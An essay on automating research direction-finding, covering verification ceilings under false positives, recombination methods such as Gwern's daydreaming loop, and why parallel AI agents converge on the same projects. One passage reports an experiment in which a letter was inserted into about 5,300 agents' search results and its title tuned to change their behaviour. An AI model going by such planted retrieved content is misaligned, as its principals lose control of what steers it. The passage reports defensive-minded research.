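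The assumption that runs are independent is optimistic. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama 3 8B had an average success rate of 27% per try on a set of 128 problems. If every problem were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them within ten tries, but the rates for individual problems imply only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of them. A second model tended to fail on the same problems.

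Research directions probably vary even more, which is a reason to search over them. Imagine 100 directions, of which one succeeds in 1% of runs and the other 99 never do. The average hit rate is again 1 in 10,000. A program that picks one direction at random and spends all 30,000 runs on it has about a 1% chance of finding anything. If it instead spends 300 runs on each direction, the total is the same and its chance is about 95%. So giving the model many different starting points may matter more than finding the perfect wording. This works even if the program can't predict which directions are promising, provided that it can detect a success.

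### When the check accepts worthless results

Recognising a success takes the most effort in that plan. Suppose the check accepts every real result but also 1% of worthless ones. From 30,000 runs, it will accept about 3 real results and 300 worthless ones, so only about 1% of the accepted results are real. If each accepted result took nearly a month to verify, as the AES attack did, verifying them all would take about 25 years.

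A program that simply submits one of the accepted results gains almost nothing from most of its runs. Iyengar derives an exact formula for this case. Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of worthless results that the check accepts. If the check accepts every real result, the chance that a run produces an accepted result of either kind is s = h + f(1 − h). The chance that a result drawn at random from the accepted ones is real, counting it as a failure if there are none, is

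(h/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The second factor approaches 1 as n grows, which leaves h/s as a ceiling that no number of runs can raise. With a proof checker, f is practically zero, the ceiling is 1, and the formula reduces to the chance of at least one success. The table applies it to the illustrative numbers above:

| Runs | Cost at $10 each | Chance of submitting a real result, with a proof checker | Same, with a check that accepts 1% of worthless results |
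|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1,000 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 500 | $5,000 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | $50,000 | 39% | 1.0% |
| 30,000 | $300,000 | 95% | 1.0% |

With the weaker check, the last $295,000 buys nothing. For half of the accepted results to be real, the check's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000, the same as the hit rate, so rarer discoveries require a stricter check.

A proof checker may still reject good work, for instance when the model finds a correct argument but fails to translate it into the checker's formal language. Such errors only cost money. If half of the good proofs fail this way, the program needs 60,000 runs instead of 30,000. The checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement means what it should and is worth proving.

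Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed the same ceiling in practice. They had models write short programs repeatedly until one passed a set of tests, then ran more thorough tests on the programs that passed. For weaker models, so many of the accepted programs were wrong that even unlimited attempts could not match one attempt by GPT-4o. They also calculated the best number of attempts when a correct program earns 1 point and a wrong one that passes the first tests loses 4. For the four models they plotted, it was five or fewer, even though they treated computing as free.

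This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy ones in its first few attempts, so the programs that pass later are mostly for hard tasks, where a wrong program is more likely to pass. An open research problem is presumably a hard task from the first attempt. Stroebl and colleagues studied only coding, used models that are now old, and did not try methods that make the attempts more varied. Their numbers will not carry over to research, but the ceiling will, because it follows from arithmetic.

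In more recent measurements, Iyengar found that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes pass the tests more often. For checks that give a score instead of a yes or no, Iyengar attributes the higher pass rate to where the cut-off is set, so adjusting it could help.

Adding a second check to a weak one helps less when their errors are related, as they usually are. If the errors were unrelated, a second check that also accepts 1% of worthless results would leave about 3 real results and 3 worthless ones in the illustrative case. But Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote makes matters worse when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. This happened with real judges on MATH-500, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

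Iyengar's solution is to measure a check's errors on a small set of tasks with known answers, then decide how to divide the budget between attempts and checking. The method came within 0.8 points of the best possible division on every benchmark tested. A laboratory would have trouble using it on open problems, because it would need a set of similar problems with known answers.

### A score that arrives only at the end

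Besides recognising successes, a program that searches over prompts must learn from its scores which prompt is better. This takes many runs when successes are rare. Suppose a new prompt doubles the hit rate from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. After 10,000 runs of each, the program expects one success from the old prompt and two from the new one, which is too small a difference to show that the new prompt is better. To detect the difference at a 5% significance level with 80% power, it would need about 235,000 runs of each prompt. It could have made a discovery with the old prompt in about a sixteenth of that combined total. By contrast, about 80 GSM8K questions per prompt are enough to tell 60% accuracy from 80%.

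A search that receives only "success" or "failure" at the end of a long project therefore nearly always compares zeros with zeros. Agrawal and colleagues designed GEPA partly to get around such sparse scores. A run that scores zero still produces pages of reasoning and error messages that a model can learn from. For instance, a model reading the failed AES runs might have diagnosed Claude's pessimism.

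GEPA could still have discarded that insight, because it keeps a rewritten prompt only if the score improves on the first few tasks. If a working attack scores one and everything else scores zero, the prompt that told Claude to keep trying would have scored zero at first, like the prompt before it, and GEPA would have dropped it. Changing the rule to keep ties would save that prompt, but it would also save every useless rewrite that scored zero.

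The search would get more information from V if V gave credit for partial progress. This is easy with ciphers because their rounds are numbered, so an attack can score higher for breaking more rounds or for using less computing. For other problems, someone has to invent the intermediate scores. AlphaEvolve's users have to do this themselves, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead the system to valid solutions.

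Intermediate scores can also lead a search into small improvements that never add up to a discovery. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, argues that a loop without an outside source of direction tends to settle on minor refinements of its current best result, because the score doesn't show which direction to take next. Its own system sends these decisions to a program that stores one researcher's taste. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) concludes that search methods depend on strong evaluation signals, and that there is no standard way to measure research ideas. Designing V is also a form of steering, because whoever decides what counts as progress also decides which partial results the search will build on.

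## Producing new directions by combining existing ideas

A search over prompts can refine a direction only after something has proposed it. One way to propose directions without a person is recombination, joining existing ideas that nobody has joined before. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture on unit distances was a success of this kind. A program can easily list combinations, but finding the few worth pursuing is much harder, and people faced this problem long before language models existed.

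### Swanson's link between two literatures

In 1986 Don Swanson showed that published papers can contain discoveries no one has noticed. If papers in one field link A to B, papers in another link B to C, and no paper mentions A and C together, then A and C may be connected, and the possible connection is worth testing.

Swanson's A was Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers and other extremities. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a tool for biomedical discovery, describes how he linked it to fish oil. A few reports described Raynaud's patients with unusually viscous blood and unusually stiff red cells. Swanson then searched the literature on these blood factors for articles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil in the diet makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible, which made it a possible treatment.

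Other researchers did test the idea, in a trial that gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil, reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Among patients with the primary form of the condition, 5 of the 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks in a cold test that had triggered them before, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients with the secondary form, which accompanies another disease, did not benefit. The trial was small, its result was modest, and few people followed it up. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched for papers on both fish oil and Raynaud's and found five. Three were about text mining, one was the 1989 trial, and the last found no significant effect in patients with a related disorder.

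Wren also measured how hard the link would have been to find automatically. His program built a network of 112,805 diseases, drugs, genes and other items from nearly 13 million medical records, then ranked the items by the links they shared with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th, or 1,512th under a measure that favours more specific links. Magnesium, which Swanson had connected with migraine, ranked higher, at 166th and 458th. According to Wren, Swanson's method in these examples required him to suspect a pair first and then look for the B that joined it, rather than start from one item and work down a list of candidates.

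Later programs are hard to assess because, according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, their developers almost always tested them by reproducing Swanson's early examples. A developer who already knows that the answer is fish oil can adjust the program until it produces that answer.

### How many combinations there are

The economist Martin Weitzman (1998) built a theory of economic growth on the same idea in *Recombinant Growth*. In his model, new ideas come from combining old ones, much as new plant varieties come from crossing existing ones. Each successful new idea can then be combined with others. He concludes that possible ideas are abundant, so growth is ultimately limited by people's capacity to turn them into usable ones.

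The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates how quickly combinations of ideas can multiply. A stock of 100 ideas gives 4,950 pairs. If 1% of them work, the next round starts with 149 ideas and 6,076 untested pairs. Growth is slow at first, but there are 1.6 million pairs to test by the fifth round and 153 million by the sixth. At $1 million per test, the entire US GDP of 2020 would have paid for only 21 million tests.

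Research techniques multiply in the same way. Among 1,000 known techniques there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. These counts give one measure of what a human hint is worth:

| What the person names | Pairs left to try | Triples left to try |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |
| One technique | 999 | 498,501 |
| Two techniques | 1 | 998 |
| Three techniques | – | 1 |

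If only one pair works, a blind search needs about 250,000 attempts on average to find it. Naming the pair eliminates nearly all of those attempts, and naming just one of the two techniques cuts the search by a factor of 500. Levent Alpöge gave a hint of this kind when he proposed a combination for the Riemann hypothesis. Such a hint can fit in one sentence, so the length of the human messages in a transcript is a poor measure of how much they contributed.

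This measure is rough. If 50 of the pairs worked, a blind search would find the first after about 9,800 attempts, so the hint would be worth less. But a model may miss the connection even when it has the right pair, so each pair might need several attempts. A check that accepts 1% of worthless results would pass about 5,000 bad pairs along with the good one.

Exhaustive search is infeasible if combinations can be any size. By the essay's calculation, just 266 ideas have about as many possible combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. The essay also describes a 2018 model by the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, who argue that even a superintelligent AI would eventually face more combinations than it could search efficiently.

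### Gwern's daydreaming loop

Gwern proposed that language models should search combinations in the background, when nobody has asked them anything. The inspiration was the way unrelated thoughts surface in people's minds when they are resting. The loop has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The program draws two concepts at random from a store of facts and ideas.
2. **Generate.** A model looks for a non-obvious connection between them. The sample prompt suggests asking, for instance, whether the two represent similar problems in different fields. The model then writes up its most interesting finding, such as a hypothesis or a research question.
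3. **Filter.** A critic, which can be the same model with another prompt, scores the finding from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. **Store.** Findings that score well go into the store, where later draws can combine them with something else.

Gwern expects pairs to be enough, because the loop can build larger combinations in stages. If A, B and C together make a good idea, the critic only has to rate one of the three pairs as interesting. If that pair is A and B, their combination goes into the store, and a later draw can add C.

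This would require far fewer draws. With 1,000 concepts, a program drawing triples at random would need about 166 million draws on average to find a particular one. Drawing A with B takes about 499,500 draws on average, and drawing the stored result with C takes another 500,500, for a total of a million. This assumes that the model spots the connection each time and that nothing else enters the store. The reduction also depends on the critic keeping a half-finished idea before anyone knows its use. Gwern recognises that some triples contain no interesting pair and guesses that they are too rare to matter. No measurement supports this guess, and it may be wrong in mathematics, where two tools can look useless together until a third is added.

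The search is expensive because the vast majority of pairs lead nowhere. Gwern extrapolates from the human brain to put the overhead at up to 20 times the cost of ordinary use, but also says a good system might cost a hundred times as much per task. He calls this a "daydreaming tax" and thinks only researchers, heavy users and autonomous agents would pay it. Developers could recover some of the expense by training smaller, cheaper models on the results. The program can't permanently rule out the pairs it has tried, because a dull pair may become interesting after the model has learned something new.

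Gwern also worries that the loop may find ideas that the critic wrongly accepts. Storing these false positives makes the problem worse, because the loop then builds later ideas from them.

Another objection, from the software engineer Sean Goedecke, is that big ideas may come from experiments with surprising results, in which case it is unfair to expect a model to produce them by reflection alone. He thought mathematics was the strongest evidence against this explanation, because it requires no laboratory and models had still produced nothing interesting in it. Models have since produced a great deal in mathematics, so his explanation fits the record better now than when he offered it.

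### Attempts to build the loop

The software is simple to write, and several people have tried it. Years before Gwern's proposal, Smus used GPT-3 to look for connections between two random notes from his collection. The results were often nonsensical and sometimes funny.

Goedecke's *Practical notes on getting LLMs to generate new ideas* describes what goes wrong when models combine ideas. He tried five models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, and all of them tended to make vague connections. Given fungal networks and touch screens, a model might suggest a touch screen that uses the networked nature of fungi, without sensibly explaining how it would work. Sampling random facts to combine was also difficult, because a model repeatedly asked for one returns the same few. Goedecke ended up asking for twenty facts at a time about one discipline after another and merging the lists by hand.

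Goedecke got better results after he restricted the concepts to mechanisms and gave the system a specific problem that he knew well. The prototype then produced "a few genuinely novel ideas" that seemed promising to him, although he does not report testing any. Both changes reduced the vagueness, and knowing the problem also let him tell good ideas from bad ones. But this version involves human steering, because a person chooses the problem and recombination supplies only the approach.

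The blog *Daydream // Residue* (2026) follows the original design more closely. A scheduled program samples saved notes, feeds and its own earlier output, and looks for the same mechanism under different names in unrelated fields. Most runs produce nothing. The blog lists 18 surviving entries but not the number of runs, so the hit rate is unknown.

zby's *DayDreaming Dagster Pipeline* tested whether models could invent the daydreaming loop itself. It gave a bundle of concepts to models available before mid-2025, had them write essays, and used model-written scores to pick the best. Some of the top essays described the loop. The experiment has the same weakness as the tests based on fish oil, because it set out to recover a known idea from concepts that someone had already put together.

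*Interrupting the Loop* (2026) provides more controlled evidence that outside material helps. It studied a base model, one trained only to continue text, as it read its own output with no task. Without interruption, the model degenerated within a few hundred tokens and did not recover. Periodically changing the subject increased the surprise and connection that judges found in the text. This supports the sampling step in Gwern's loop, but text can be surprising without containing a research direction worth pursuing.

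The same paper gives some reason to doubt that making word choice more random would work as well. Changing how the model chose words roughly doubled the share of four-word sequences that did not occur in the training data, but inside a loop it made no detectable difference to the ideas. *ReMIND* (2026) relies partly on this kind of randomness. It gives a model two distant concepts, such as the periodic table and tarot, and runs the same prompt with low randomness in a "wake" phase and high randomness in a "dream" phase.

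### Relevance can hide the useful pair

Trying only combinations that look relevant would reduce the cost. Good researchers seem to do this. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, quoted in the essay on growth, wrote that useless combinations hardly ever enter an inventor's mind. Charles Jones also assumes in his 2021 growth model that people can sort through combinations for free and spend money only on the promising ones.

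A model learns what is relevant from what people have already connected. A similarity search for Raynaud's would return mostly papers on Raynaud's, and before Swanson those did not discuss fish oil. Shahhosseini and colleagues also note that retrieving similar papers to help a model think of ideas keeps the ideas accurate and up to date, but close to known clusters of work. Gwern suspects that the most distant connections may be the important ones, in which case there is no easy way to save money by filtering.

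Some systems follow explicit links between concepts instead of looking for similar text. Shahhosseini and colleagues cite results in which one of these systems, GoAI, scored 3.83 for novelty, compared with 2.44 for plain prompting. But following links soon stops narrowing the search. In Wren's network, most items were indirectly connected to most others, because nearly everything shares a neighbour such as "blood".

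Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, tried to separate relevance from familiarity and measured what happened. They started with 16,068 papers on language models and had a model break them down into short statements of method, which they grouped into 273 "idea atoms". A research direction is a set S of three atoms. They gave each set two scores:

- Coherence, C(S), measures how plausibly the atoms could appear in one paper. It comes from a small model that learned which atoms occur together.
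- Unavailability, U(S), measures how far the set is from anything that existing groups of authors seem ready to propose, judging by their past papers.

After putting both scores on a common scale, the program ranks the sets by

(1 − β) × C(S) + β × U(S),

where β runs from 0 (only coherence counts) to 1 (only unavailability counts). Scoring all 3,353,896 triples takes less than 15 minutes. A language model then writes up the selected ones as proposals.

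To test the ranking, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025, which left 191 atoms and 1,143,135 triples. They took the top 10,000 and checked how many appeared in papers from 2025. There were 2,424 combinations to find, including 1,411 whose atoms had never occurred together in an earlier paper in the collection:

| Ranking | 2025 combinations found | Of these, entirely new |
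|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 21 | 12 |
| Coherence only (β = 0) | 762 | 29 |
| β = 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| β = 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| β = 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Coherence alone did 36 times better than chance, but 733 of its 762 hits were combinations that researchers had used before. For new combinations, it did only 2.35 times better than chance. Giving some weight to unavailability raised this to 3.24 times but lost many familiar hits. Selecting for relevance therefore does exclude some new combinations, and correcting for this helps a little, though even at β = 0.4 the shortlist missed 97% of the new combinations.

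It is unclear how much a miss should count against the system, because the aim is to find directions that researchers would overlook, and they evidently did not overlook a combination they published within a year. Some of the 10,000 combinations that nobody published may be excellent. Artiles and colleagues call the test an early proxy and say that proper validation would take years. Researchers may also have avoided some combinations for good reasons, including safety, and the unavailability score cannot detect those reasons.

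### How people and models judged the ideas

For the main comparison, Artiles and colleagues used all 273 atoms and set β to 0.7. They compared the resulting ideas with ideas from combinations chosen by Claude Opus 4.7, by Gemini 3.1 Pro and at random. Claude wrote up all the ideas, so only the choice of atoms differed. The system's clearest advantage was that its ideas repeated each other less than those of the two language models.

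The advantage in quality was smaller. Ten raters with postgraduate degrees each assessed one idea from each source without knowing where it came from. The system and Claude tied at 4.03, random triples got 3.75 and Gemini got 3.68. With ten ideas per source, these differences are too small to mean much. Random triples did surprisingly well, which suggests that a capable model can make almost any combination sound reasonable.

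Artiles and colleagues then had an automated research pipeline refine all 40 ideas, run limited experiments on them and write a report on each. GPT-5.5 compared the reports in pairs. The system scored 0.633 for average rank, where higher is better, compared with 0.574 for Claude, 0.495 for Gemini and 0.295 for random triples. Random combinations therefore looked much worse after the experiments than before them, though the change of judge may explain part of the difference. On a sample of these comparisons, GPT-5.5 agreed with individual human experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

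These rankings show which reports the judge preferred, but not whether any of the 40 ideas led to a useful result. Two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies*, judged ideas only as written abstracts. Their system starts from a recent paper on language processing and its references. A team of agents, each modelled on one of the paper's authors, searches for knowledge from other fields, proposes ideas and criticises them. The system produced 2,027 ideas over three rounds. Only 13% were novel by the main measure, which is based on whether similar abstracts appear among the ten most relevant papers, compared with 11% and 7% for two earlier systems.

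A language model then compared 402 of the better ideas with papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Each idea went through five comparisons. The generated ideas won an average of 2.2 against accepted papers and 2.7 against rejected ones, which places them between the two. The model could distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones, so its scores are somewhat informative. But the abstracts of the generated ideas described predicted results, while the conference papers came from completed work.

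These systems would be limited to the concepts they start with even if they had a perfect critic. Shahhosseini and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining existing concepts, exploring a given space of ideas, and changing the space itself. Recombination is the first kind. Artiles and colleagues accept this limit for their own system, which would need another way to create new atoms. Gwern's store grows, but only with ideas that began as pairs of old ones.

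## Whether many AI researchers spread out or converge

A hundred agents cost about a hundred times as much as one, but they explore a hundred directions only if each chooses a different one. The earlier example assumed this spread by having a program give 300 runs to each of 100 directions. If the runs had picked their own directions and all chosen the same five, the chance of a success would have dropped from about 95% to about 5%.

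Agents that work together lose some of their effort too. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that making a swarm of agents ten times larger helps only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. By the same rule, making the swarm a hundred times larger would be like giving the single agent nine to 25 times as many tokens. Economists see similar losses in large teams of people, which they call "stepping on toes". Ord's estimate covers agents sharing one task, so it probably includes effort lost to coordination as well as to repeated work.

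### When two ideas count as different

The simplest way to measure variety is to count duplicates. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each of several topics in language-model research. After they removed near-duplicates, only about 200 per topic remained. Experts in the same study rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. The two findings are compatible, since a model can produce a few hundred novel ideas and keep repeating them.

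A count like this depends on where researchers draw the line between a duplicate and a variation, and it ignores how far apart the remaining ideas are. *QD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, describes a program that stores only hypotheses a model classifies as new. The store kept growing, but after about the first 100 evaluations the average distance between its entries hardly changed, probably because the new entries fell within the range the old ones already covered. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) also distinguishes the number of hypotheses from how different they are. Removing duplicates during a search produced more unique hypotheses, but only changing how the program selected experiments made them less alike.

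Researchers usually measure the distance between texts by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then compute the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and lower otherwise. But embeddings also reflect wording. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) compared fitness ideas from people and from a model. Two people's recommendations to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37. The model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Because models phrase things more uniformly than people do, embeddings can exaggerate how much more models repeat ideas.

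Sorting ideas into categories and checking how evenly they cover the field mostly avoids this problem. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) did this in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, starting from 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier studies that had probably inspired it. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those studies and asked each model for a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the nine, then labelled every human and AI idea with one of seven reasons for doing the study and one of seven kinds of method.

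A need to link separate literatures or methods motivated 12.1% of the human ideas, but between 47.1% and 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues report the spread of reasons for the ideas across seven categories as entropy. That spread is equivalent to about six equally popular categories for the humans and between three and four and a half for the models. In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model gave a narrower range of reasons.

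The prompt may explain part of this, because telling the models to look for gaps across the supplied papers invites answers about connecting them. The seven categories are also very coarse, so a hundred quite different proposals could get the same label as a hundred copies of one. Individual ideas still looked reasonable, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than the human papers for identifying a precise bottleneck.

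### Ideas that stay near the starting papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared AI ideas with what human researchers did in the same areas. They took papers from three leading machine learning conferences and grouped those that cite the same earlier work. This gave 19 research areas with 1,035 papers from 2022 to 2025. They repeatedly drew five related papers from an area and gave an agent the titles and abstracts. Four frameworks turned this material into an idea:

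- A plain request asked the model for one novel idea.
- The idea stage of The AI Scientist wrote an idea and revised it, over five rounds in all.
- ResearchAgent planned a problem, a method and experiments in turn, with other agents scoring each stage.
- AgentLaboratory had a "postdoc" and a "PhD student" discuss a plan.

Each framework ran with six models, and the 51,360 runs produced 37,802 valid ideas. Every framework prompted the models for novel ideas, and AgentLaboratory prompted them for ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

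| Average measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to each other, within an area | 0.82–0.84 | 0.77 |
| Distance from the centre of the area | 0.091 | 0.121 |
| Similarity to the five starting papers | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The human papers in the last row are follow-on work that cites at least two of the five. The gap between 0.77 and 0.83 is hard to interpret in practical terms, but in the second row the AI ideas are about a quarter closer to the centre of their area. More surprisingly, ideas from different models or different frameworks were nearly as similar (0.81–0.84) as ideas from the same one.

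Tang and Yang also separated each idea into a question and its methods. The question already appeared in the five starting papers for 85.1% of the ideas, and the methods did for only 62.6%. The agents therefore mostly kept an existing question and varied the approach, which is only part of finding a research direction. Without the same percentages for the human follow-on papers, it is unclear how unusual this is.

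The evidence on impact is weaker. An idea that nobody has pursued has no citations, so Tang and Yang looked up human papers that closely resembled the AI ideas. These papers averaged 50.4 citations, compared with 54.9 for papers from the same area and year. The difference is only about 8%, and for The AI Scientist it could be due to chance.

Several features of the study probably make the AI ideas look more concentrated than they are. Its main measure relies on embeddings, so uniform wording can make ideas look more alike. The starting papers also overlapped a lot. The 2,140 sets of five drew on only 1,035 papers, so each paper appeared in about ten sets on average, and many ideas shared a starting paper. The agents saw five abstracts and were told to build on them, while the people who wrote follow-on work had presumably read far more and run experiments. The models were also small, with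 0.8 to 35 billion parameters.

The concentration is probably still real. Chen and colleagues used a measure that depends much less on wording and found a narrow range in stronger models. The size of the effect remains uncertain.

### A hundred and twenty agents pick a project

Agents given no starting papers also crowd into the same projects. Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, summarises *Many agents, few projects*, an experiment in which Averroes Labs let 120 agents running frontier models each choose an AI safety project. Their choices were as crowded as if they had split evenly over about 60 projects. Fantl says people spread out far more.

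Averroes Labs then gave agents a short procedure:

1. Divide the field into 5 to 10 distinct options and list two or three example projects under each.
2. Give each option a weight for how much promising work it contains, judging by the examples and ignoring how crowded it seems.
3. Draw one option with a real random number generator, using the weights.
4. Divide the chosen option in the same way and draw again, until what remains is a single question that a first experiment could test.

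With this draw, the agents were as spread out as if they had chosen evenly among about 890 projects. That is more projects than agents, so the figure presumably measures how rarely two agents chose the same project. If so, 120 agents would cover about 52 different projects without the draw and about 112 with it. The added spread seems to come from the random number, since agents that listed their options and then took their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents with no help.

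The draw will sometimes select a project that the agent considers second-rate, and Averroes Labs could not measure how much value is lost this way. If a second copy of a project is worth nothing, the draw is worthwhile as long as the average project it selects is worth at least roughly 46% (52/112) as much as the average favourite. Repeating a study has some value as a check on the first attempt, which raises that figure. The procedure also suits a field with many agents much better than a single agent working alone, which has no other agents' projects to avoid duplicating.

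Anyone who controls the harness can put these steps in every prompt. Agents with different owners have no common prompt, so Fantl tried to reach them with a public letter. The team tested about 50 versions of the letter by inserting a link to it in the search results of about 5,300 agents, which ran on six Claude and GPT models. A new title that matched what the agents were searching for raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that ran the procedure from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. Orders in the title or opening line made agents skip the letter. Asking agents to pass the letter on to colleagues reduced its use among Claude Opus agents from 56 of 105 to 29.

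The letter had far less effect when agents were not looking for advice. None of the 221 OpenAI agents doing a literature review opened it. Uncoordinated agents therefore can't be relied on to find a remedy for crowding by themselves, even when someone has published one.

### Why copies of a model agree

Deng and colleagues trace the lack of variety partly to training. A birdwatcher and a software engineer know different things, so they tend to propose different fitness products. A model learns from the writing of both and draws on the same pooled knowledge in every session. Preference training adjusts the model towards answers that human raters liked, which combines the tastes of many raters and further favours typical answers. Within a session, early ideas also influence later ones, as happens with people. This account is plausible, but the experiments test ways of increasing variety and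 do not show how much each stage of training reduces it.

Identical context can itself make agents converge. Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice*, an experiment published on a small independent website, had forty copies of one Claude model each choose a number from 1 to 100, and all forty chose 37. When told to pick a number that few of the others would, most copies looked for something random in their surroundings. They found a session identifier and did arithmetic on it, but they all had the same identifier, and 18 arrived at 60. Copies that had a private token or could run a command to generate a number matched each other about as often as random picks would.

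Choosing a research project is a far more complex task, but the repeated candidates in Fujimura's development runs suggest that the same thing happens there to a lesser degree.

Some of the agreement may come from good judgement. If one project is the most promising, a hundred accurate agents will all prefer it. Each choice would be right for an agent working alone, and effort is wasted only because the others chose the same project. Better models won't necessarily fix this, and those with better taste might agree even more.

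### What increases variety, and at what cost

Giving AI researchers different starting material should be a strong remedy for convergence. Tang and Yang's ideas looked unoriginal because they stayed close to the five papers they started from, so papers that are further apart should produce ideas that are further apart. Anthropic applies this principle by giving its parallel agents different starting directions. However, starting points chosen without regard for whether they make sense can lead to worse proposals. In the comparison by Artiles and colleagues, proposals from random triples of concepts ranked clearly last once there were experiments to judge.

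Using several different models adds less variety than hoped. Tang and Yang's figures suggest this, and *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that certain briefs, keywords and prompting strategies made individual ideas more novel, but the models still proposed similar solutions, mostly digital ones. This finding also relies on embeddings, so some of the similarity may be in the wording rather than the ideas.

Deng and colleagues had more success with instructions, at least for fitness products. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not make its ideas as varied as people's. Assigning each session the perspective of a different ordinary person, such as a "Zumba-loving college student", made ideas differ more between sessions but repeat more within each one. To reduce the repetition, the researchers had the model draft short titles, revise them to be more different,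 and only then write out the ideas. Together, the two techniques produced more variety than the human participants did. The main experiments used GPT-4o, an old model, but the researchers repeated them with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether personas work as well for research is worth testing, since an odd perspective there may lead to questions that nobody can answer.

A random draw can also help within a single project. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) describes a system in which an agent lists several hypotheses with probabilities and the software samples one. In one case the options were to combine two successful approaches (0.5), try a larger model (0.3), or change how training penalised errors (0.2). According to the paper, variety alone is not enough, and the agent also had to inspect earlier attempts so that it could return to a promising idea that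 had failed only because of faulty code.

Memory of earlier attempts is useful, but it can also keep an agent stuck on one approach. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) found that separate runs of the same agent often stalled at quite different scores, each in its own region of possible solutions, and that much more computing did not get them past this point. The remedy is to split a run periodically into several copies. Each copy keeps the files and results so far but starts with an empty conversation, and after a fixed period the run continues from the copy with the highest score. On 13 long research and engineering tasks, this improved a normalised average score by 66.0% over a single run, and by 44.4% over the best of several separate runs given the same amount of computing.

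In this study, variety and quality rose together. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) likewise concluded in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* that agents with more varied ideas do better on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning tasks. But both studies used automatic scores, which made it easy for the agents to discard bad ideas.

Letting agents read each other's work does not seem to make them inventive. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server, reviewed each other's studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages. The agents were good at checking work but produced few new ideas, and Times Higher Education reported that their studies were less novel than human ones (*Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, 2026). However, people had set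 the research topics and about two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so the project is weak evidence of how agents spread out when they choose their own topics.

Training a model for variety is another option. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's coverage of seven research paradigms from 0.738 to 0.943, where 1 is the maximum. Its scores for originality and citations also rose in all 36 fields tested. Part of the gain in coverage came from swapping some of the model's actions for less familiar ones early in training.

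Search algorithms that reward variety have done less well on quality. *EvoGens* (2026), which evolves a population of ideas, beat its competitors on novelty and diversity but did not produce the highest-quality ideas. *Heuresis* (2026) compared six search strategies on three machine learning problems, with 3,222 scored runs. The choice of strategy could shift the results towards quality, diversity or novelty, but no strategy improved the best available trade-off between quality and novelty. No idea was rated "Original", and of the few with as little as "Minor Similarity" to earlier work, only one reached a top ten for quality.

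## Choosing which directions deserve the effort

A program soon has more distinct directions than anyone has the time or money to pursue, whatever strategy generates them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 200 different ideas on a single topic for very little money. In a later study, researchers needed about 103 hours to carry out each such idea, so one person working full-time would need about ten years for all 200. At the price of the AES project, 200 projects would cost $20 million.

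So far, people have often made the selection. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of The AI Scientist's successor picked three of 256 candidates by hand for a workshop, because model judges are often unreliable. The workshop accepted one of the three.

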